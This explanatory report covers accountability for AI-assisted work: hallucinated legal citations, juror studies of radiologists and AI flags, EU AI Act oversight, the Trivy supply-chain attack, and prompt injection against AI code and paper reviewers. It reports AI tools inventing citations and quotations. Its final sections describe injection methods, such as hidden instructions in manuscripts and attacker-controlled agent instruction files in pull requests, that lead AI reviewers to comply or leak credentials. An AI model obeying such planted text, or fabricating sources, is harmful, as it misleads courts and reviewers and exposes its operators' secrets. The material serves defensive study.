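Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that writes about legal AI. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database had listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. It grew by an average of about 87 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and about 150 a month after that.

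Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied in a decision that a party relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, but the database also covers invented arguments and evidence.

The count can't show how often lawyers file invented citations, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and there is no matching count of filings prepared with AI. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented citations. Many entries don't involve lawyers. Of 50 listed decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 29 concerned people representing themselves, 19 lawyers, one an expert witness and one a judge.

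### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Outside court, a contract may be all that determines who pays for an invented reference. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report, costing about A$440,000, on the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

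Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

The repayment settled the matter between Deloitte and its client without requiring a public account of who had checked the references. Castel, by contrast, questioned Schwartz and LoDuca under oath and published what each had done. The repayment also gave no remedy to outside readers who had relied on the report. A contract could require named reviewers and evidence of their checks, but the client would have to ask for them.

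### What a signature settles

A signature rule makes clear that whoever signs a filing is responsible to the court for it. LoDuca couldn't pass the blame to Schwartz, and the Lexos lawyers couldn't pass it to the colleague who used ChatGPT. The rule reduces responsibility blur, but it doesn't settle whether a signer also owes someone damages.

The signature doesn't show that anyone checked the citations. Avianca's lawyers, the council's solicitor and the lawyer for Feldman's co-defendant each found invented citations in another party's filings. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers didn't alert the court, which declined to award them fees. WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025) asks whether courts now expect lawyers to catch their opponents' invented citations. A Minnesota court has since called one lawyer's failure to do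 so "troubling", according to the ABA Journal, but didn't sanction him because he hadn't cited any fake cases himself.

Courts can also ask for evidence of checking. The English court warned that in future hearings of this kind, it would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical measures to prevent misuse. A firm could keep a record of who opened each cited case and in which database. Copies of the cases are weaker evidence, since Schwartz responded to an order for copies with more text from ChatGPT. A link to the official judgment would be harder to fake, but someone would still have to read the judgment.

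## Liability and the duty of human oversight

The sanctioned lawyers broke a clear rule by signing filings without reading the cases. A reviewer who examines the output carefully and still misses a fault is harder to judge. The reviewer may have dismissed a correct flag, or the tool may have missed the fault too. Whether the tool flagged the fault may affect how other people judge the mistake.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

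Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how jurors judge radiologists' mistakes in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

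The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had also examined the scan and had either found the abnormality or missed it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates. These were the main results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
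| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right. Agreeing with the AI did little to protect the radiologist unless participants also knew the AI's error rate. With at most about 270 people in each version, the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

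The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of a tool's negative results that are wrong. In the earlier example of a spreadsheet with 1,000 generated cells, the tool left 933 cells unflagged, two of which were faulty, so its false omission rate was about 0.2%. Bernstein thinks such figures help because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. A low rate could also help because, if a tool that rarely misses anything missed this bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

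Bernstein said that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. When a reviewer has dismissed a flag, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are false alarms. That share was 73% in the spreadsheet example, which would give a juror good reason to think that a careful person might dismiss a correct flag.

Hindsight probably made participants harsher in every version. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. A correct AI flag may make the miss even harder to excuse, because it suggests the abnormality was visible at the time.

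The percentages don't predict real verdicts, since a jury in court hears expert witnesses and discusses the case before deciding. They may still affect settlements, which resolve most malpractice claims, because lawyers who expect a jury to blame the radiologist have a reason to settle for more.

### Following a flag to avoid blame

Both of Bernstein's cases involved a missed abnormality rather than an unnecessary scan caused by a radiologist following a false alarm. Lawsuits over unnecessary scans are probably less common, so radiologists have a legal incentive to follow flags even when they doubt them.

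Suppose missing a bleed does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A scan is worth ordering if the flag has more than a 1% chance of being right. But suppose the radiologist bears a tenth of the harm from a miss, through a lawsuit, and only a hundredth of the harm from an unnecessary scan. For the radiologist, a scan is worth ordering if the flag has more than a 0.1% chance of being right. Flags with a 0.1% to 1% chance of being right would lead to scans that do more harm than good.

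The radiologist may correctly judge that the flag is almost certainly false and follow it anyway. This looks like over-reliance, but it needn't come from automation bias. Training people to recognise automation bias wouldn't change the radiologist's calculation.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey about a tool for detecting brain bleeds, found that 21 of 65 radiologists (32.3%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer may therefore be able to find a flag that the radiologist dismissed years earlier.

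The worry can fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports on a tool for prioritising chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable doing so, partly because they had access to the patient's history and earlier images and the software didn't. Neither study measured how often fear of liability changed a decision.

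The order in which a radiologist and an AI system review a scan also affects blame. In a follow-up experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the flag and again afterwards, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

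Jurors gave the radiologist credit for a careful process, which gives reviewers a legal reason to form their own view before opening the tool's flags. There is also modest evidence that doing so reduces over-reliance. But the second reading didn't help the patient in this case, since the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. A reviewer could also imitate a careful process by recording a hasty first opinion.

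Developers who check AI-written code are much less likely than doctors to be personally sued. But their employers can create the same incentive if they discipline developers for dismissing correct flags but ignore the time wasted on false alarms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A tool that checks spreadsheet formulas would rarely count as high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants could. The Act's oversight rules would then apply to the people who check its rankings.

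The Act separates the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
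- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The provision on automation bias only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias. It sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong output. An on-screen warning might count towards this duty, although general warnings had weak and mixed effects in experiments with chatbots.

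Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if its purpose calls for it. A lawsuit can take years, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may lose the evidence of what the reviewer saw.

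IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can show who holds a role, but not whether they have the training or authority to perform it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, on 27 July. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

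| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

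### When reviewers lack the time or authority

Article 14 assumes that a person who can override a system will be able to notice when they should. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives several examples in which this assumption failed.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices. Many passed them without proper review because management set targets for the number issued.

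Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem of time as a simple condition. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. A team that receives 60 outputs a week and needs 30 minutes for each has 30 hours of work. If it has 40 hours available and the load grows by 30% a year, it will run out of time in just over a year. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay that by about 2.6 years.

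The organisation may not notice when this happens, because it sees only the faults that reviewers find. Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults when they have enough time. In 1,000 outputs, they find 16 faults and miss four. If the volume doubles and the catch rate falls to 40%, they miss 24 but still find 16, so the number of faults found does not change.

Naito hasn't measured these limits, and the argument applies best where anyone can submit material, as in courts and patent offices. It applies less well to a company, which can restrict how much AI-written code its staff submit. Naito does cite some evidence for the underlying effect, from research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

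The Act partly addresses this objection by requiring deployers to give overseers the "necessary support". That support arguably includes time, but Articles 14 and 26 set no limit on workload.

Regulators can also reply that oversight is only one control and that the organisation remains accountable if oversight fails. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, warns that human oversight isn't a "silver bullet" and advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The EDPS's earlier paper warns organisations not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability. Article 26 is consistent with this view because it places its duties on the deployer, not the individual overseer.

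That reply is persuasive about who should answer for a failure, but it doesn't make the check work. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Making their employer accountable wouldn't have improved their judgement, though it might have given the employer a reason to measure the catch rate and add a better control. Articles 14 and 26 also don't determine who must compensate an injured person. Other laws do, and a court applying them may still focus on the reviewer.

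### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced its title term for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen by accident or by design.

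*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about the idea, mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. US investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone and was too distracted to react in time. But they also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure drivers paid attention.

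The Uber case shows that a person can deserve some blame and still take blame that belongs to someone else. Asking what a reviewer could have done helps in judging how much they deserve. The EDPS paper uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

A Polish adviser whose manager had prohibited changes lacked the third condition, so blaming that adviser for a wrong result would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone. The term doesn't fit the lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata*, because he could have opened the cited cases or refused to sign. Many reviewers of AI output fall between these two cases, since they may have a reject button and every relevant file but only two minutes to use them.

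Bernstein's experiment couldn't show whether jurors put radiologists in a moral crumple zone, because the lawsuits concerned only the radiologist. Jurors who could also have blamed the hospital for its workload or the AI company for its product might have divided responsibility differently. In a European survey of radiologists that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

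### Shared review with one name on it

In code review, AI tools can replace part of the human reviewer's judgement, but the reviewer remains responsible for the result. Suppose an AI tool highlights three passages in a long change, and the reviewer reads only those before approving it. The tool's selection has in effect replaced the reviewer's judgement about what needs reading, but the approval covers the whole change.

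*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about how they expected code review to change over the next five years. Many thought AI would handle routine checks before a person looked at the code. They also expected people to remain responsible, some because of the risk of lawsuits. One predicted that developers would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it.

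Dorner and colleagues conclude that developers remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who actually evaluates the code. Their survey recorded expectations, so it can't show how often this happens or whether it leads to more faults.

Academic peer review has a similar problem. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The researchers assigned to those papers remained responsible for the reviews.

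Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that whether reviewers can defend their opinions matters more than whether they used AI. A reviewer who reads a paper, forms an opinion and uses AI to improve the wording can still defend that opinion, but one who submits an AI-written objection without being able to evaluate it can't. Ye calls the second case "unowned judgment" because the review affects the paper's fate but nobody can explain or defend it.

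In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, banned AI from one group of reviews and allowed limited use in another. It used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken the ban, and it rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with the suspected violations. Such a test can show that a reviewer used AI, but not whether the reviewer understood and agreed with what it wrote.

Ye suggests identifying the judgements that a named person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct. In a paper's review, these might include the paper's novelty, its main weaknesses and the final recommendation. This is similar to the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed for AI companies and has the same limitation. Ye's work is a position paper, so there is no evidence yet that these checkpoints improve reviews.

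### Dividing the duties for one code change

The EDPS checklist calls for documented roles, realistic workloads, records of overrides and a procedure for settling disagreements. It covers automated decisions about people, but the same measures can help with AI-written code. In an invented example, a payroll company uses a coding agent to change how its software calculates overtime. An AI reviewer flags a possible double count of shifts that run past midnight. The human reviewer believes another part of the program removes the duplicate.

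Each person has a separate duty and leaves a separate record:

| Person | Duty | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Author, who asked the agent for the change | Understand the change, test it and answer questions about it | The purpose of the change, the tests run and the parts AI wrote |
| Tool owner, who maintains the AI reviewer | Know what the tool checks, measure its errors and retest it after updates | Its version, coverage, recall and false-alarm rate |
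| Reviewer | Examine the change before opening the flags, then decide on each flag | The first opinion, and the evidence for accepting or dismissing each flag |
| Approving manager | Give the reviewer enough time, make sure that someone settles disagreements, and decide whether to release the change | The reviewer's workload, the outcome of any disagreement and the release decision |

The reviewer could test the theory by entering a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and checking whether the program counts eight hours. If the result is unclear, a second engineer should examine the change without seeing the reviewer's conclusion. The company should name a payroll specialist in advance to settle any disagreement between them, because the manager may not know enough about the code.

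Suppose the reviewer dismisses the flag, the manager releases the change, and the company overpays 300 workers. The records would help investigators find out what went wrong:

- If the reviewer dismissed the flag within seconds and ran no test, the review was careless.
- If the reviewer had 40 changes to check that day and the agreed limit was 12, the manager failed to provide enough time.
- If 19 of the tool's last 20 flags about dates were false alarms, the dismissal is easier to understand, and the tool owner should explain why nobody had fixed the problem.

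If the AI reviewer had raised no flag, investigators would start with its coverage record. If the record wrongly listed overnight shifts as checked, the tool owner would be at fault. If it listed them as unchecked, the human reviewer should have tested one. The author should have tested one in either case.

More than one person may have failed, but dividing duties among employees doesn't reduce what the company owes its customers and their workers. The company has to correct the payments even if every employee followed the procedure.

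The records also change the reviewer's incentives. If dismissing a flag requires a written reason and accepting one takes a single click, people will accept more false alarms to save time. At two minutes each, written reasons for 98 false alarms would take more than three hours. The company could require reasons only for serious flags, as long as it required them for both accepted and dismissed flags.

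Reviewers may also follow flags defensively if they expect managers to use the log against them. The EDPS checklist recommends investigating the causes of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat, and letting operators halt a system without fear of reprisal. The tool owner's figures on the tool's error rate also offer reviewers some protection, provided the company measured them before anything went wrong. Bernstein's mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes, and a manager who reads the log with that information may be too.

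## The compromise of the Trivy security scanner

In March 2026, criminals gained control of the release process for Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security. They published altered versions that stole passwords and access keys from the organisations that ran them. The tools in the earlier cases made mistakes, but no outsider had taken control of them.

Trivy looks for outside software components with known vulnerabilities, and for passwords, tokens and private keys left in files. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of security problems in research software, used it for both purposes. Trivy isn't an AI system, but it is a co-audit tool when it checks a coding agent's work. If the agent adds an outdated component or writes a password into a settings file, Trivy can flag the problem before a person accepts the change.

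The attack didn't depend on whether a person or an AI had written the scanned code. It could have worked through any checking tool that runs in the same place, including an AI reviewer.

### Why the scanner could reach passwords

Many teams run Trivy in a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test each change, package the software and publish it. Publishing requires credentials, such as keys for logging in to a cloud account or uploading a release. Trivy doesn't need most of these credentials to scan code, but it often runs on the same machine as steps that need them.

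Many GitHub pipelines run the scanner through trivy-action, an add-on that Aqua also publishes. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* explains that if someone changes such an add-on, the pipelines that use it run the new code with full access to their secrets.

Teams usually choose a version of trivy-action by its tag, a label such as 0.34.0 that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with permission to change the project can move a tag to different code, according to Microsoft (2026). A team can therefore keep requesting the same version and receive different code.

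### From the first breach to the malicious release

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a configuration mistake and stole a token with broad access to the Trivy project, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

The official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), gives a likely explanation for how the attackers kept their access. The team took a few days to replace its credentials and didn't revoke all the old ones at once, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

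On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved the tags of trivy-action and of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner, to point to malicious code. Three days later, they used separately stolen credentials to put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software.

| Component | When the malicious code was available (UTC) | Approximate duration |
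|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 hours |
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 to 20 March, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 to 23 March, 01:40 | 10 hours |

Aqua Security says it contained the 19 March attack at about 20:38, but the altered trivy-action tags stayed available for another nine hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a single period of risk for Docker Hub, from 18:24 on 19 March to 01:36 on 23 March. Organisations that downloaded Trivy from there would be safer using this longer period when they check their records.

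Published counts of the altered tags also differ. GitHub's advisory reports that the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags and all seven of setup-trivy's. Aqua Security gives 76 in its timeline but 75 in its technical analysis. The better figure is 76, which Microsoft also reports.

### Stolen credentials and normal scan results

The malicious code searched the memory of build machines and more than 50 file locations for cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. On developers' own computers, the malicious version of Trivy also installed a program that could download more malware later.

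The real scan still ran, and Microsoft found that pipelines finished with the output their operators expected. The investigations showed that the attackers had used the tool for theft, but not that they had falsified any results, for example by hiding a vulnerable component so that a reviewer would accept it. But anyone who can change a scanner's code can probably change its results too, so it would be sensible to repeat any scan run by a malicious version.

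Common ways of testing a co-audit tool wouldn't have revealed this theft. If a team had seeded an error by adding a component with a known vulnerability, Trivy would presumably have flagged it while the malware copied the team's keys, so precision and recall would have looked normal. A team was more likely to detect the theft by noticing unexpected network connections from the build machine or someone using the stolen keys.

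### The breaches that followed

The European Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used it to obtain a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and secured the key the next day.

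By then the attackers had taken about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. It came from the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, at least 29 of which were other EU bodies. Another criminal group published the data on 28 March.

The compromise also spread to LiteLLM, a software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of it, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the breach to a compromised copy of Trivy in LiteLLM's pipeline. They run the company, and they identify three weaknesses that contributed:

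- All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps.
- The credentials for publishing releases were long-lived and available in that environment.
- The pipeline didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy.

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports the security company CloudSEK's estimate that the LiteLLM attack affected about 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK reconstructed which organisations might have been exposed, so the figure isn't a count of confirmed breaches.

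Another scanner maker was among the victims. Checkmarx (2026) reports that the Trivy attack gave intruders access to its GitHub repositories on 19 March. Four days later they published malicious versions of its tools, including the add-on for its scanner KICS. On 22 April they used credentials left in a cache to release more, and on 9 May they altered another Checkmarx tool.

Attackers may also have stolen source code from Cisco, but SC Media's *Trivy supply chain intrusion reportedly compromises Cisco source code* attributes this claim to an unnamed person close to the matter.

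TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, also targeted other software. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that investigators estimate the whole campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and led to cleanup costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Australian police charged two alleged members in August 2026.

### Why frequent checking increased the risk

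A security scanner is a valuable target for attackers because organisations trust it, install it widely and run it where it can reach sensitive credentials. Organisations that run the scanner most often are the most likely to run a malicious version before anyone removes it.

Among teams that used the altered trivy-action tags, those that scanned their code more often were more likely to run the malicious code. A team that scanned once a week, at a random time, had about a 7% chance of scanning during the 12 hours of exposure, while a team that scanned every change, many times a day, would almost certainly have been exposed. Never scanning would have avoided this attack but also missed the vulnerabilities that Trivy finds.

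Adding a second scanner has a similar drawback, because attackers can compromise it too. A team that used both Trivy and KICS in March could have run malicious code twice within a week.

CERT-EU still recommends regular vulnerability scans after investigating the Commission's breach. But organisations should count a checking tool's access to secrets as a risk of using it. AI reviewers may need particular care because attackers can also manipulate them through the text they process, without changing their code.

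### Choosing a fixed version by its hash

A hash is a long code calculated from the contents of a file or a version of a program, so any change to the contents produces a different hash. If a pipeline requests trivy-action by its hash instead of its tag, moving the tag has no effect. Using a hash would have protected teams from the altered tags, as long as the hash was for a safe version.

The one exception was versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025, which downloaded setup-trivy without pinning its version. A safe copy of trivy-action could therefore install a malicious copy of setup-trivy. Pinning a version gives full protection only if everything it downloads is pinned too.

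GitHub also offers immutable releases, which are supposed to prevent changes to a version after it is published. According to GitHub's advisory, this feature protected 0.35.0, the only trivy-action tag that the attackers didn't move. Aqua Security says the tag may also have stayed in place because it already pointed to the code that the attackers had used as their starting point.

Aqua warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, perhaps because the attackers turned on immutability after changing them. The badge is therefore weak evidence that a version is safe, and Aqua recommends relying on the hash instead.

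A team that pins versions has to install security fixes itself. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) suggests installing a new package only after it has been available for a minimum time, such as seven days. That would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4, which Aqua removed after about three hours, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM. It wouldn't have helped with the altered tags, because their version numbers were already old. Waiting can also delay an urgent fix, so a team may need a way to make exceptions.

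Customers can't use a hash in this way for an AI reviewer that runs on its maker's servers, because they never receive a copy of the program. They have to rely more on limiting what the reviewer can access.

### Replacing credentials and making them expire

If the attackers kept their access in the way the advisory suggests, replacing all the credentials at once would have prevented the attack of 19 March. If a team creates new keys while an intruder can still use an old key to read them, the intruder can steal those too. Cancelling every old key first prevents this, although the team may be unable to publish anything until the new keys are ready.

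Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a theft goes unnoticed. The attackers published the malicious versions of LiteLLM about 33 hours after the last malicious version of Trivy was removed from Docker Hub. A publishing token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless to them by then. Short-lived credentials might also have prevented the second wave of malicious Checkmarx releases, which came a month after the first.

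They would have been less effective on their own for the European Commission, because the intruders used the stolen key on the day they got it and created another access key for an existing user. The Commission would also have needed to prevent the original key from creating new ones.

### Keeping the scanner away from secrets

A scanner can run in a separate environment that contains a copy of the code but no publishing keys. If LiteLLM had done this, the compromised copy of Trivy could still have run, but it wouldn't have found the keys that the attackers needed to publish malicious versions. Isolation can work even when nobody knows that the tool is malicious.

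LiteLLM has since rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff planned separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of test, and the company released a clean version from the new pipeline on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

Isolation doesn't protect the code that the scanner has to read, or any passwords left in it. Checkmarx therefore also recommends allowing build machines to connect only to approved addresses. This would have blocked the malware's main route for sending out stolen data. But if that route failed, the malware could try to upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Many pipelines need access to GitHub, so a team would also have to restrict what its GitHub token could do.

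### Verifying releases

A digital signature can show who published a program and that nobody has changed it since. Aqua Security found that the original code behind the trivy-action tags carried GitHub's signature, while the malicious replacements had none. A pipeline that required the signature could have rejected the replacements.

Signatures offer less protection when attackers control the official release process, as they did for Trivy 0.69.4, because a malicious version may then carry a valid signature. GitHub's advisory tells users to check the signing date as well. A copy signed on 1 March, for example, predates the attack of 19 March. This check helps with cleanup after an attack, but users couldn't have used it to detect the attack before anyone knew when it had begun.

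Comparing a project's releases across sites can reveal some malicious versions sooner. The two versions added to Docker Hub on 22 March had no matching releases on GitHub, so an automatic check for matching releases could have rejected them. People who built Trivy from its main source code avoided the malicious versions because the attackers never added their code there.

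## AI reviewers that read text written by an attacker

The criminals behind the Trivy attack had to take over the scanner's release process. Manipulating an AI reviewer can take much less effort, because the reviewer has to read the work it checks, and whoever wrote that work may want it to pass. A programmer can put text aimed at the reviewer in a code change, and a researcher can hide such text in a manuscript.

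### Why instructions in the text can work

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. A visitor could type a command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction.

Language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives its operator's instructions and the submitted material as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, which makes prompt injection harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule it out.

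Models often follow instructions hidden in the text they review. The organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML tested this before their 2026 submission deadline by hiding a harmless request in papers to include two phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models complied more than 80% of the time. Models might comply less often with a request to change their verdict.

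Prompt injection can do two kinds of harm:

- **A wrong verdict.** The AI reviewer passes faulty work or praises a weak paper.
- **Misuse of access.** The AI reviewer leaks a password, changes code or does something else that the attacker couldn't do directly.

Researchers have manipulated AI reviewers into approving flawed work. An attacker can also misuse a reviewer's access even when its verdict is correct, as a vulnerability in the code-review service CodeRabbit showed.

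### The CodeRabbit vulnerability

CodeRabbit's AI reviewer comments on pull requests. In January 2025, a researcher at the company Kudelski Security found that he could run his own code on CodeRabbit's servers by submitting a pull request. Amiet (2025), in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, describes what the servers could reach:

- CodeRabbit's accounts with AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic
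- the password for its database
- a private key that could read and change code in customers' GitHub repositories, including private ones

Amiet's attack exploited RuboCop rather than the AI model. RuboCop is one of dozens of ordinary analysis programs that CodeRabbit also runs, and it could execute code that came with a submission. While the service was running Amiet's code, its AI reviewer posted a comment warning that the pull request was a critical security risk.

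Amiet's title gives the number of exposed repositories as one million, CodeRabbit's own count of the repositories it reviewed. The GitHub key probably gave access to fewer, since Amiet notes that the count likely included repositories on other sites. But more than 80,000 GitHub accounts and organisations had installed CodeRabbit.

CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of its systems, but RuboCop ran outside it. In CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the chief executive reports that staff disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three and moved the tool into the sandbox within 12. The company found no other service outside the sandbox and added automatic checks to prevent services from running outside it.

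CodeRabbit's investigation, which relied on the company's own records, found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or used the flaw maliciously. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations, to confirm that it worked, and wasn't looking for earlier intruders.

Qodo, a competitor, also fixed a flaw that could have let outsiders run code on its systems. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* likewise reports no sign of exploitation.

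### Which permissions mattered in build pipelines

Many software projects now run an AI reviewer automatically when someone submits a change. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, attacked such reviewers in real GitHub pipelines, using temporary repositories. They tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Their attacker could only do what any outsider can, such as opening a pull request. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

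The main weakness was in the files that project owners use to give coding agents standing instructions. The pipelines loaded these files from the submission, so a stranger's text had the same authority as the owners' instructions. Attacks through these files succeeded against seven of the nine models, while attempts to steal credentials or mislead the AI reviewer through the description of a change succeeded against only three.

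Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction-file attacks, and newer models may do even better. But each attack was run only five times per model, and an attack that fails five times could still work up to 43% of the time.

Three permissions mattered most for theft: accessing a token that the pipeline left in its working folder, running shell commands, and accessing the owner's secrets while handling a stranger's submission. Google's standard setup doesn't grant the third. Isbarov and colleagues enabled it with an option that Google documents with a security warning.

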